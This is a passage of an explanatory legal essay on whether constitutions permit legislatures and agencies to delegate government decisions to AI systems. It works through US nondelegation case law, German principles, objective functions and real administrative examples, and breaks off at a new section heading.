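# Constitutional limits on delegating decisions to AI systems: the US nondelegation doctrine and the German essential-matters principle

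## Delegation, and what it means to hand a decision to an AI system

In constitutional law, delegation means that a legislature gives someone else the power to make binding rules or decisions. Modern states depend on it. For example, a parliament passes a law on food safety or housing aid that empowers a minister or an agency to fill in the details and decide individual cases. A law that grants such power and sets its limits is called an enabling statute.

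How far a legislature may hand an open-ended decision to an AI system is a constitutional question as well as a practical one, because constitutions restrict how much a legislature can delegate. In the United States, the nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to give away its legislative power, and a statute that delegates power must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever exercises it. In Germany, the essential-matters principle (*Wesentlichkeitstheorie*) requires parliament itself to decide what is essential, above all for the exercise of fundamental rights. Both rules developed around delegation to people, such as ministers, commissioners and civil servants, but public offices now also use software to read applications, rank claimants and, in some settings, decide the outcome.

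### Why legislatures delegate, and why constitutions limit it

Legislators delegate partly because they know too little to write every rule themselves. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argues in *Proposing a Balanced Approach to Delegation of Legislative Power* that Congress lacks the technical expertise to regulate medical devices or hazardous waste with the necessary precision. Some rules may also need to change faster than a legislature can vote. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, a legal study of machine learning in US agencies, imagine a financial regulator that adjusts the rules of electronic trading in real time. The volume of decisions is another reason to delegate. Before four German local authorities tried out an AI tool for long-term care applications in 2026, an application took 85 days and 260 minutes of document work, according to *Deutschland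 kann KI*, a report by Germany's federal digital ministry (BMDS).

The expertise that justifies delegation also makes the recipient hard to supervise. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, describes how an agency knows more than the legislature and may drift from the legislature's aims. Caputo expects both problems to reappear when people delegate to AI systems, and looks to administrative law for ways to manage them.

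Constitutional limits respond partly to this problem of control. Voters can remove a legislator who votes for a bad rule, but they cannot remove a civil servant who writes one. For this reason, the people's representatives in Congress must make the law, as the National Constitution Center's *Interpretation & Debate* puts it. A second reason is the separation of powers. In a 1928 passage reproduced in Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power*, the US Supreme Court called it a breach of fundamental law for Congress to transfer its legislative power to the President. The same passage allowed the branches to help one another within the limits of "common sense and the inherent necessities of the governmental coordination". A stricter rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, bars the government from giving private parties unsupervised governmental authority, as the Congressional Research Service's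 *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains. The third reason, which weighs most in Germany, is the protection of rights. Before the state interferes with someone's liberty or property, an elected assembly should have debated the grounds in public, and the person affected should be able to read them.

### From voters to the caseworker

*Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, 2000) describes parliamentary government as a series of delegations. Voters empower members of parliament, parliament empowers ministers, and ministers empower civil servants, down to the caseworker who grants or refuses an application. Accountability runs in the opposite direction, with the caseworker answering to a superior, the minister to parliament, and parliament to the voters. In the United States, the chain starts from two elected institutions, Congress and the President,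 which both oversee the agencies. German constitutional law requires a chain of legitimation, through which every exercise of state power must be traceable to the people.

Strøm borrows two problems from the economics of principals and agents. In adverse selection, the principal picks the wrong agent, and in moral hazard, the agent behaves badly once in office. Parliamentary systems may cope well with bad selection, in Strøm's view, but are less certain to correct bad conduct afterwards. Both problems have rough equivalents in software. A ministry can buy an unsuitable system, or buy a suitable one and fail to notice what it does with unusual cases.

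The last link has always involved judgment. *Street-Level AI* (2025), which compares language models' rankings of homeless households with official scoring methods, notes that scores usually inform caseworkers' decisions without determining them. Caseworkers have discretion, the freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes.

An AI system can enter the chain of delegation at any point below the voters. A legislature can name one in a statute. An agency can use one to write rules. Coglianese and Lehr imagine a workplace-safety agency that simulates how employers would respond to several draft regulations and has the program select the draft that scores best on a goal the agency has set. A caseworker can consult a system, or an office can let the system issue the decision. The company that builds the system also gains influence over the result, although nobody in the chain elected or appointed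 it.

### What the software does

Some software only measures, such as the machine learning the US Postal Service uses to read handwritten zip codes. Each digit has a right answer that a person could check. Measurements can still affect legal decisions. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limited how many radio stations one owner could hold in a market, it relied on audience figures from Arbitron, a private company. Coglianese and Lehr report that a federal appeals court found no improper delegation because the FCC alone still judged whether a combination of stations served the public interest.

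Other software advises a human who makes the decision. In the German town of Nettetal, a 2026 pilot used an AI-supported service for housing-benefit applications, and a human caseworker kept the final decision. BMDS states that no AI system decided a case on its own in any of the programme's 20 projects. The ministry also warns of "automation bias", the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without thinking about it. A caseworker who approves every suggestion this way makes the final decision only formally.

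Whether software advises or decides can also depend on the decision in question. Since 2010 the French family-benefits agency has used an algorithm to score recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* found that a high score accounted for nearly seven in ten of the more than 100,000 people whom the agency flagged for investigation each year. Human investigators then visited homes and examined bank records. The score was advice on whether to cancel a benefit, since it did not cancel any itself, but it came close to deciding who received a visit.

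A third role is to apply fixed rules. Benefits software, for example, uses the formula in the law to calculate an amount from income, rent and family size. The result is an automated decision, meaning that software determines its content, and it is fully automated if no human decides in the individual case. But it requires no judgment, because only one answer is lawful if the formula and data are correct.

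That changes when software chooses the criteria or the outcome itself. Los Angeles feeds data from street sensors into a learning system that sets the city's traffic lights. Coglianese and Lehr observe that no official picks when a light turns red, and none can really explain the timing. They also imagine a pipeline regulator whose system predicts a leak and orders a shut-off with no human involved. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) develops methods for software to learn from past cases whom to give which kind of housing, with Los Angeles as the motivating example.

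The border between measuring and choosing is disputed. Coglianese and Lehr argue that even a system that writes rules works like a measuring instrument once officials have supplied the options and the goal. The strength of their argument depends heavily on how much the goal leaves open, and therefore on how the system is instructed.

### How a system receives its instructions

Translating a statute into code leaves gaps even in a rule-based program, which seems the safest kind for a legislature because people write down each criterion and the program can follow the statute line by line. For *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits*, researchers without access to the official source code rebuilt the French housing-benefit calculation and interviewed the ministry staff who write the law. They found that developers had made many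 small, unnoticed choices, which the article sorts into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language that lets lawyers and programmers translate statutes together, and its designers found a bug in the official program for French family benefits in the process. Such programs are also hard to check. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) points out that earlier projects mostly compared their code with the administration's own code or calculators. That comparison will not reveal a misreading of the law that both share.

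People instruct a machine-learning predictor indirectly, by choosing the example data, the outcome to predict and an objective function, which is the quantity the algorithm is built to maximize or minimize. The algorithm then passes through the data repeatedly, adjusting itself to improve that quantity. An algorithm learning to read digits, for example, minimizes its error rate and may learn that a "2" usually has a downward-facing curve at the top. Nobody wrote that criterion, and people may be unable to find it in a large model. Software that derives or changes its decision criteria from data in this way is called a self-learning system.

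The legally important instruction is therefore the choice of what to predict. In France, for example, officials justified the risk score as a way to fight fraud, but they had trained it to predict overpayments, according to *CAF*, an analysis by the campaign group La Quadrature du Net. Overpayments are concentrated among single parents and people with unstable incomes because the rules for their benefits are complicated. A model that finds overpayments accurately can therefore still send investigators to honest people.

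To allocate support, a system needs a goal as well as predictions. In simplified form it solves

$$\max_{a}\ \sum_i \hat{y}_i(a_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c(a_i) \le B,$$

where $a_i$ is the support that applicant $i$ receives, $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted benefit, $c$ the cost and $B$ the budget. The mathematics is silent on what $\hat{y}$ should count. Researchers who interviewed policymakers for *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) showed them several candidates: fewer days on the street, housing for those most likely to die there, the most people off the streets, fewer emergency-room visits or days in jail. These goals pick different people. Someone in grave danger who will probably lose a new tenancy ranks high if the aim is to prevent deaths and low if the aim is lasting exits from homelessness. Fairness needs a definition too. The interview slides listed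 equal rates of receiving help across protected groups, and separately equal rates of leaving homelessness, and a system that achieves one may miss the other.

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model. It takes instructions in ordinary words and can plan steps and use tools such as databases. According to the OECD, agents in the German pilots check applications for completeness, request missing documents and prepare proposals for official decisions. The developer shapes the model's behaviour in training, and the public office then adds a standing instruction (the system prompt), documents and access to tools. Systems often combine fixed rules with a language model's less predictable output, as the Nettetal service aims to do.

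An agent can run without anyone first turning a vague goal into a number. An official can paste the words of a statute into the prompt and get an allocation back. But the allocation can also change for reasons unrelated to the statute. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested language models as distributors of welfare and varied only how long their answers could be. When the models had to keep their rationales short, or to a single sentence, their allocations became less fair and yielded a higher return on investment. An office that shortened the answers to save money would change its distribution policy, quite possibly without knowing it.

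### Two legal questions

There are two ways to challenge a delegation. One is to argue that the legislature said too little when it granted the power. The other is to argue that the recipient may not let someone or something else exercise that power. Passing on delegated power in this way is called subdelegation.

The US Supreme Court treated the two separately in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a 2025 case about the charges that telecommunications companies pay to fund universal service. The Court asked whether Congress had given away its power to the FCC, and whether the FCC had given away its own to a private company. The law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund* (2025), quotes the passage. By six votes to three, the Court answered no to both questions, for separate reasons. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications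 Commission v. Consumers' Research*, it found that Congress had guided the agency sufficiently, and that the agency had kept all decision-making authority and used the company only for non-binding advice.

Coglianese and Lehr distinguish two ways an agency might come to decide by algorithm. Congress might authorize the agency to use one, or it might give the power to the agency head, who then uses an algorithm the statute doesn't mention. They thought the second more likely, since statutes are not usually written with algorithms in mind. German law raises two similar questions: whether parliament has settled the essentials, and whether an authority may use software in place of an official. The answers can differ, because a precise statute may still require a human to decide, and having a human decide every case does not make a vague statute more precise.

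### An invented statute in two versions

Suppose a legislature wants to help people who cannot afford housing. "Minister" here stands equally for the head of a US agency, and the sums are in dollars or euros. Version A consists of one sentence:

> The Minister shall use an AI system to allocate housing support so as best to reduce hardship.

Version B is longer:

> 1. **Eligibility.** A household is eligible if it lives lawfully in the country, has an income below 60 percent of the national median for its size, and either has no home or spends more than 40 percent of its income on rent.
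> 2. **Criteria and order.** The Minister shall serve households without a home first, then households under a court order to leave their home, then all others. Within each group, households with children come before households without. If households are still tied, the one with the lower income per person comes first. No other criterion counts.
> 3. **Data.** The Minister may use only the application and official records of the household's income, address, members and any court order to leave.
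> 4. **Budget.** Each household served receives 500 a month for twelve months. The Minister may commit no more than 600 million a year.
> 5. **Use of AI.** The Minister may use an AI system to apply sections 1 to 4.
> 6. **Human review.** An applicant may demand a review within one month of the decision. An official with power to change the result shall then decide the case afresh.

Version B's budget covers 100,000 households a year, and a rule-based program could work out which ones. Its programmers would still have to make small choices like the French ones, such as whether a family sleeping on a relative's floor has a home. Such a program could not apply Version A until somebody wrote the missing rules. For a predictor, somebody at the ministry or the supplier would have to decide which measurable thing counts as hardship. A language-model agent could start work with Version A's sentence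 as written.

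## How the US intelligible-principle test works

A US court judging a mandate as open as Version A would start with the opening words of Article I of the Constitution, which vest all federal legislative powers in Congress. The Supreme Court reads them as barring Congress from transferring those powers, but has never read them as barring it from giving others discretion. Congress did so from the beginning. In 1790, it let three officials issue patents for inventions they considered "sufficiently useful and important". Justice Brett Kavanaugh lists this among several early examples in his concurring opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

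The test for telling lawmaking from carrying out the law comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had set a tariff of four cents a pound on barium dioxide and had let the President raise or lower tariff rates by up to half to offset differences between domestic and foreign production costs. The President raised the rate to six cents, and an importer who had to pay it sued. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that Congress keeps its legislative power as long as it lays down an "intelligible principle" that the recipient must follow. Someone who follows such a principle is carrying out the law, even if this takes a good deal of judgment.

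### What a court asks

The Court's opinions follow a fairly regular order, though it has never issued a checklist. *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) is an example. It concerned the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits for certain air pollutants at levels "requisite to protect the public health".

1. **Read the statute.** Judges settle what the words mean before they ask whether the words are sufficient. They look at the purpose of the law and the surrounding provisions as well as the disputed phrase. In *Whitman* they took "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor laxer than necessary.
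2. **Identify the recipient and the size of the power.** The bigger the power, the more guidance Congress must give. The Court remarked in *Whitman* that Congress need say very little about how to define "country grain elevators", but must say more when an agency's rules affect the whole national economy.
3. **Find the policy.** Here it is the protection of public health.
4. **Find the boundaries.** The EPA may regulate only certain pollutants, must rely on published scientific criteria, and may go no further than health requires.
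5. **Ask whether anyone could check.** The standards must allow courts and the public to find out whether the agency has obeyed them.

All of this is old law, but a post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, predicts that lower courts will further develop the attention to context in step 1 and the sliding scale in step 2, because all three main opinions in *Consumers' Research* stressed them.

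### Two laws that failed and many that passed

The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under this doctrine only twice, both times in 1935, as the *Harvard Law Review* case note *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) points out. Both rulings concerned the National Industrial Recovery Act, a central part of President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression.

| Case | Power | Guidance from Congress | Result |
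|---|---|---|---|
| *Panama Refining* (1935) | President may ban the transport of oil produced above state quotas | None on whether or when to do so | Struck down |
| *Schechter Poultry* (1935) | President may approve binding "codes of fair competition" for any industry | General aims, such as rehabilitating industry | Struck down |
| *NBC* (1943) | FCC may regulate radio networks | "Public interest, convenience, or necessity" | Upheld |
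| *Yakus* (1944) | Wartime official may cap prices | "Fair and equitable" prices, with regard to those of October 1941 | Upheld |
| *Mistretta* (1989) | Commission writes sentencing guidelines for federal judges | Purposes of punishment and lists of relevant factors | Upheld |
| *Whitman* (2001) | EPA sets air-quality limits | "Requisite to protect the public health" | Upheld |

"Fair competition" and "public interest" look about equally vague, but the Court treated them differently because the statutes differed in scope and in the guidance they provided. The FCC was licensing a limited number of radio frequencies in one industry, and the judges could use the purposes of the broadcasting law to work out what "public interest" meant there. In *Schechter*, the President could write rules for every trade in the country, and the law's general aims were no help in deciding which codes were permissible.

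The test is easy to pass. In *Yakus*, the Court said it would step in only if the lack of standards made it impossible to tell whether the official had followed the will of Congress. The statute in *Mistretta* is the most detailed of these statutes, with seven factors about the offense and eleven about the offender for the commission to consider. Justice Antonin Scalia, the only dissenter, objected that the commission did nothing except make rules. He accepted that no statute can be entirely precise, so the dispute is about degree. Judges are reluctant to overrule Congress on a question of degree, and this probably explains the long run of approvals as well as any feature of the statutes does.

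*Whitman* also established that Congress itself must supply the principle. The appeals court had found that the EPA had no criterion for deciding how much ozone or fine dust was too much, given that both may do some harm at any level. It sent the case back so that the agency could develop a criterion and bind itself to it. Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected this remedy. If Congress has delegated too much power, the agency cannot repair the statute by promising to use only part of that power, because choosing which part to use would itself be an exercise of legislative power. The Court upheld the air-quality provision based on Congress's own words. An agency's internal rules, or the objective function its engineers write, therefore cannot supply a principle that the statute lacks.

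### *FCC v. Consumers' Research*: the facts and the majority

The latest full application of the test concerns a charge that ends up on phone bills. Since 1996, section 254 of the Communications Act has required companies that carry interstate telecommunications to pay into a fund. The money subsidizes service for people with low incomes, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter the FCC works out what each company owes. If $E$ is the fund's expected expenses and $R$ the expected revenue of all contributing companies, then company $i$, with expected revenue $r_i$, pays

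$$p_i = \frac{E}{R}\, r_i .$$

The ratio $E/R$ is the "contribution factor". In the opinion's example, reproduced by FindLaw, a company expecting $100 million in revenue owes $25 million at a factor of 25 percent, and may pass that charge on to its customers. Congress did not fix the ratio or cap $E$. When the FCC proposed a factor of 25.2 percent for early 2022, the nonprofit Consumers' Research, a carrier and several consumers asked the agency to set it at zero percent, then went to court.

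The full Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the challengers. It suspected that Congress had given the FCC too much power and that the FCC had given a private administrator too much, but it ruled on neither point and instead held that the combination was unconstitutional. Two other appeals courts had already rejected nearly identical challenges, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned for the majority that giving legislative power to an agency and giving governmental power to a private body raise separate constitutional problems, so if each arrangement is lawful on its own, combining them does not make them unlawful.

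Kagan assessed Congress's delegation to the FCC by asking how much money the agency could raise and what it could spend the money on. Section 254 calls for contributions "sufficient" to support the subsidy programs. In an example from the oral argument, someone who asks a friend to order sufficient food for five people does not expect 500 boxes of pizza. The challengers read "sufficient" as setting only a minimum, but Kagan read it as setting a maximum too, since a sum far above what the programs need would be excessive.

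However, that ceiling constrains the FCC only as much as the definition of the programs does. If the FCC could make universal service mean anything it liked, it could raise any amount and call it sufficient. The word "sufficient" ties the companies' payments to $E$, but something else has to limit $E$. Kagan found that limit in the list of beneficiaries and in the conditions for subsidized services, which must be affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already in use by a substantial majority of residential customers.

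The challengers argued that the FCC could escape the statute's limits because Congress had called universal service an "evolving level" of service and had let the agency add principles of its own. Kagan rejected both arguments because the services can change over time while the conditions stay the same, and any new principle must be consistent with the statute. This is consistent with *Whitman*, since an agency may restrain itself further once Congress has set adequate limits but cannot substitute its own restraint for those limits.

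The challengers also wanted a special rule for taxes, requiring Congress to set a numerical rate or cap. Kagan answered that the Court had refused to create such a rule in *J.W. Hampton* and again, unanimously, in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989). She added that the rule would endanger many other laws, including the one that lets the Federal Reserve Board charge the Federal Reserve Banks enough to cover its expenses. A cap may also be too high to limit an agency. Under the challengers' rule, Congress could authorize the FCC to collect up to $5 trillion, while a tightly worded statute without a figure would always fail.

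### Gorsuch's dissent and the test from *Gundy*

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought section 254 failed even the existing test. He regarded the contributions as a tax, and he thought the power to tax was so great that Congress must at least set the rate or perhaps cap the total. He could find no case in which the Court had let an agency impose a domestic tax without a rate set by Congress. He noted that both of Kagan's precedents included numerical limits. The President could change the 1928 tariff by at most half, and the fees in *Skinner* could not exceed 105 percent of a sum that Congress had appropriated. He thought even a cap as high as $5 trillion would do some good, because every member of Congress would have to defend it to the voters.

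The two sides also disagreed about whether the limits had worked in practice. Gorsuch compared 1998 with 2024 and found that spending had nearly doubled after inflation, while the contribution factor had risen from less than 4 percent to almost 37 percent. Kagan started from 1999, because some programs were only getting under way in 1998, and found that inflation-adjusted spending had risen from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion by 2024. Her baseline seems fairer. The steep rise in the factor is also weaker evidence than it looks, because carriers' revenue from phone service has shrunk, and a smaller $R$ raises the factor even if spending stays level. Gorsuch acknowledged this in part.

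Gorsuch's argument about the statute's wording was stronger. Section 254 says the FCC must "consider the extent to which" a service meets the criteria. Since 1997 the agency had read this as requiring it to weigh every criterion, but not as requiring a service to satisfy each one. Kagan treated each criterion as a separate requirement, relying partly on the government's statements at oral argument. She also left open whether two further provisions, on "advanced" and "additional" services, contain enough guidance. Gorsuch described this as the first time in a long while that the Court had faced a delegation and found no way to save it.

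He would prefer to replace the modern test altogether. He had set out his alternative in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), a case about a law requiring sex offenders to register. Congress had left it to the Attorney General to specify how the law applied to people convicted before it passed, roughly half a million of them. Kagan, writing for four justices, read the law as an instruction to register them all as soon as feasible, and upheld it. Gorsuch saw a free hand to decide whether they had to register at all. In his dissent he named three things that Congress may do:

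- decide the policy and let others "fill up the details";
- make a rule depend on facts that the executive finds;
- give the other branches tasks that fall within their own constitutional powers.

For Gorsuch, the decisive question is whether Congress made the policy judgments itself. The 1928 tariff would pass because Congress had already decided what should follow from a difference in production costs, and the President only compared those costs. A mandate to regulate in "the public interest" would be much harder to defend.

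For a time the Court seemed close to adopting this test. According to the *Harvard Law Review*, four justices signaled support for a stronger doctrine in *Gundy*, and Kavanaugh, who took no part in that case, sounded receptive soon afterwards. But in 2025 Roberts joined Kagan's opinion, and Kavanaugh wrote separately to defend the existing test, which he said respects the President's power to carry out the laws. Commentators disagree about how final this is. The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change* calls the majority opinion "a ringing reaffirmation" of the precedents. The Cato Institute's *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* argues that none of those precedents prevents the Court from striking down a law in future. Both are right, but a challenger today would still need two more justices' votes.

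### Who reads the limits after *Loper Bright*

Another reason Kavanaugh gave for leaving the test alone is that the Court now controls agencies in other ways. One is *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended forty years of deference to agencies under *Chevron* (1984). Under *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, which gave the agency a large say in how far its own power reached. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, including how much power it confers. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but courts decide the limits of that discretion.

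In *Consumers' Research*, the Court upheld the statute but left the FCC with less discretion under it. *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research*, from Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that favors a stricter doctrine, notes that Kagan cited *Loper Bright* while giving the FCC "far more limited powers". Gorsuch warned that some existing programs might now be illegal, such as subsidies for high-speed services that most households had not yet taken up.

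There is some tension here with *Whitman*, because a court may rescue a statute by narrowing it but an agency may not. The justification is that judges only identify limits that Congress enacted. But if Gorsuch is right about the wording of section 254, the judges supplied the missing limits themselves, and people are again subject to rules that Congress did not make.

### The major questions doctrine and the tariff case

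The Court also controls delegation through the major questions doctrine, which concerns whether Congress has delegated a power rather than whether it may. Judges require clear statutory language before they conclude that Congress gave the executive a power of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that the phrase "best system of emission reduction" did not authorize a nationwide shift away from coal. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), it held that a power to "waive or modify" rules on student aid did not include a power to cancel $430 billion of debt.

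The largest such case so far is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President respond to foreign threats with a list of measures, one of which is to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. President Trump declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the Act. They started at 10 percent on imports from all trading partners and at one point reached 145 percent on most Chinese goods. On February 20, 2026, the Court held six to three that the Act does not authorize tariffs.

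The six agreed on an ordinary reading of the text. The Act lists nine things the President may do, and none mentions tariffs or duties. The government could not name a statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, may regulate the trading of securities but not tax it. The Act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids anyone to tax.

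The six justices in the majority split over whether to apply the major questions doctrine as well. Roberts, joined by Gorsuch and Barrett, applied it, pointing out that Congress had always delegated tariff powers explicitly and within strict limits, such as a cap of 15 percent for 150 days, and that no President had used this Act for tariffs in almost fifty years. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough, so they did not join that part. Kavanaugh, in a dissent joined by Thomas and Alito, would have upheld the tariffs and would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs.

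Only three justices applied the major questions doctrine in this case, but six would probably accept it in a dispute over a purely domestic program. All three dissenters had been in the majority in *West Virginia*, and in *Consumers' Research* Kavanaugh described the doctrine as a normal presumption in domestic matters. Its main limit is that Congress can satisfy it by speaking plainly. As Gorsuch wrote in his 2025 dissent, no rule of interpretation helps when Congress gives up its power clearly and unmistakably. In that situation, only the nondelegation doctrine can still restrict the delegation.

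In a separate dissent in the tariff case, Thomas argued that the nondelegation doctrine protects only core legislative power, meaning the power to make rules under which the government can take away someone's life, liberty or property. He thinks Congress may delegate its other powers freely. He counts the power to impose import duties among them because he regards importing as a privilege, not a right. Gorsuch, by contrast, treats taxation as the power that Congress must guard most closely. Thomas's version of the doctrine covers fewer laws, and might not cover one that only hands out government benefits, but it is not necessarily more lenient where it applies. No other justice joined his opinion.

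### Developments since June 2026

On June 22, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without explanation to hear a refrigerants company's challenge to EPA rules on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of heat-trapping chemicals (Clark 2026, *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*). Under a 2020 law, the EPA divides a shrinking allowance of these chemicals among companies, and the challengers argued that Congress had not told the agency how to do so. The case gave the justices an opportunity to modify or replace the intelligible-principle test, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*. The refusal sets no precedent, but it leaves in place the lower court's approval of the EPA's method.

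A week later, the Court changed who controls delegated power in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It overturned a 1935 precedent and let the President dismiss the heads of agencies that Congress had meant to be independent, according to Reason's *Here are some ways SCOTUS can constrain federal agencies* (2026). In *Consumers' Research*, Kavanaugh had suggested that the Court either do this or apply a stricter nondelegation test to independent agencies. Now that the President can dismiss the heads of these agencies, there is little reason to adopt the stricter test.

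The ruling makes an agency's decisions easier to trace to an elected President, but it also makes every broad statute more consequential, because the President now controls powers that Congress once spread among independent commissions. Reason calls on the courts to respond with the nondelegation and major questions doctrines, and quotes Gorsuch's remark that they have "no shortage of tools". Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees that broad delegations for emergencies and national security invite abuse but rejects Gorsuch's remedy. The remedy also fits those fields poorly, since both Gorsuch and Kavanaugh accepted in *Consumers' Research* that the nondelegation doctrine has less force in foreign affairs, where the President has constitutional powers of his own.

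## Whether a goal given to an AI system is an intelligible principle

In the nondelegation cases that have reached the Supreme Court, Congress gave power to people, such as the President or the members of a commission. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, asked what changes when officials leave their decisions to software, a practice he called "cyberdelegation". The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for Cyberdelegation and Its Risks* (2016) defines the term as reliance on computer programs to make government decisions. Coglianese and Lehr, who adopted the term, argue that a statute authorizing machine learning should easily pass the intelligible-principle test, because such a system cannot work without a clear goal.

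### The argument from the objective function

The argument has three premises:

1. A machine-learning system needs an objective function, and people have to supply it.
2. An objective function states a goal in quantities that someone can measure, which makes it more precise than a phrase like "the public interest".
3. Courts accept "the public interest" as an intelligible principle.

If a vague goal counts as an intelligible principle, a precise one must too, so a statute that authorizes an AI system with a precise goal should satisfy the nondelegation doctrine. Coglianese and Lehr add that a Congress that deliberately authorized machine learning would know that the software needs a goal, and would probably write a clearer one than usual.

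In their example of a model for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), programmers first write several possible rules, each specifying whom it covers, what they must do and what happens if they don't. The model then simulates employers who want to maximize their profits. OSHA does not know in advance how employers would react to a new rule, so machine learning works out the most profitable response for each simulated employer. Finally, the program compares the results and selects

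$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \{r_0, r_1, \dots, r_n\}} J\big(y(r)\big),$$

where $r_0$ is the option of making no new rule, $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the rules that the programmers wrote, $y(r)$ is the predicted result of rule $r$, and $J$ is OSHA's objective function. People supply the list of rules and $J$, while the software supplies the predictions and the comparison. Coglianese and Lehr expect this to work only where regulators understand an industry well enough to simulate it, since no past data can come from a world with the new rule. But where it does work, they think the important discretion stays with the people who set it up.

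### Who chose the goal

Those people, however, work for OSHA, not Congress. Suppose $J$ is the dollar value of the injuries a rule prevents minus the rule's cost to employers. One rule prevents 100 injuries at a cost of $20 million, and a stricter one prevents 150 at a cost of $50 million. The stricter rule prevents 50 more injuries for another $30 million, so OSHA's staff decide which rule scores higher when they value a prevented injury at more or less than $600,000.

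*Whitman* is therefore a serious obstacle. If an agency cannot save a statute by adopting its own limits, it cannot save one by writing an objective function, and a software developer certainly can't. Coglianese and Lehr predict that Congress would put a goal in the statute. If Congress did so, *Whitman* would be no problem, because the principle would be in Congress's own words. But they also claim that an objective function "will by necessity provide sufficient intelligibility". That would have to be true no matter who wrote the function, and under *Whitman* it is not true when an agency or a developer writes it.

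Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, repeat the bolder claim and expect it to hold even if the Supreme Court revives the nondelegation doctrine, because machine learning requires goals of "mathematical precision". But a court has to determine whether an official obeyed Congress. If the agency wrote the goal $J$, judges can verify that the software maximized $J$ without learning whether Congress wanted it maximized.

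### Precise measures and the aims of a statute

Cuéllar was also less confident that officials could state their goals well. People who agree on a general goal, such as safe food at a reasonable cost, often disagree about how to pursue it. Officials can easily say that economic sanctions aim to change the target country's behavior, but carrying out sanctions involves political trade-offs. When a program is used, its builders' choice of analytical technique implicitly determines how those trade-offs are made.

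Officials justified the French risk score as a way to find fraud but trained it to find overpayments, so its target was precise but differed from its stated purpose. The same could easily happen under Version A of the housing statute. Suppose the ministry measures hardship by nights spent in a homeless shelter, because shelters keep records. Someone who sleeps in a car for 200 nights a year would then have a recorded hardship of zero and rank below someone who spends 40 nights in a shelter. The software would optimize this measure consistently, but few people would call the result the best way to reduce hardship.

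A mismatch like this usually makes the agency's action unlawful without making the statute unconstitutional. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves what "hardship" covers. They could probably rule out a program that minimized the government's spending on emergency rooms. They would have more trouble reviewing a choice between preventing deaths and preventing evictions, because both reduce hardship and Version A does not rank them.

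Even a well-chosen goal leaves open which facts about a person the system will use. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, bases two objections on this. The first is that government should judge people by criteria it has announced. In *Allentown Mack Sales & Service v. NLRB* (1998), a company refused to bargain with a union because it doubted that most of its workers still supported the union. The National Labor Relations Board's official standard was "reasonable doubt", but it actually required employers to prove that the union had lost its majority. The Supreme Court held that an agency may not announce one standard and apply another. Bell argues that a learning system does this because it derives its own standard from the data and applies it consistently without disclosing it.

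Bell's other objection is that a rule needs a sensible connection to its purpose. If an algorithm found that truck drivers' accidents correlate with their credit scores, certain genetic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse, and an agency turned this pattern into a licensing rule, Bell expects that courts would strike the rule down as arbitrary unless the agency could show why these traits make someone a dangerous driver. Coglianese and Lehr disagree. In *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, their summary in The Regulatory Review of their own article, they write that officials need only show that a rule optimizes a well-constructed objective function relevant to the policy. I think Bell is right about this example, because a driver who raised a poor credit score would get a license without driving any better.

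Bell still sees some value in the technology, because simple rules make mistakes too. A 1960 rule, for example, barred airline pilots from flying once they turned 60 because the risk of a heart attack rises with age, although many older pilots were healthier than younger ones. An algorithm that considered more factors would ground fewer safe pilots.

Both objections rest mainly on administrative law, which Congress can change by statute, so they threaten particular decisions more than the delegation itself. But they overlap with the last step of the intelligible-principle test, which is whether anyone could check that the agency has obeyed Congress. Bell warns that even the head of an agency may be unable to tell exactly which policy an algorithm is applying. A court will then struggle to tell whether that policy is the one Congress set. The standard can also change while the program is in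 use. *Deciding Whether Software Will Eat the Bureaucracy*, also by Cuéllar and published in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of a program that freezes the assets of organizations above a level of suspicion set by statute, while its algorithm keeps redefining that level as new information arrives.

### Language models that write the rules

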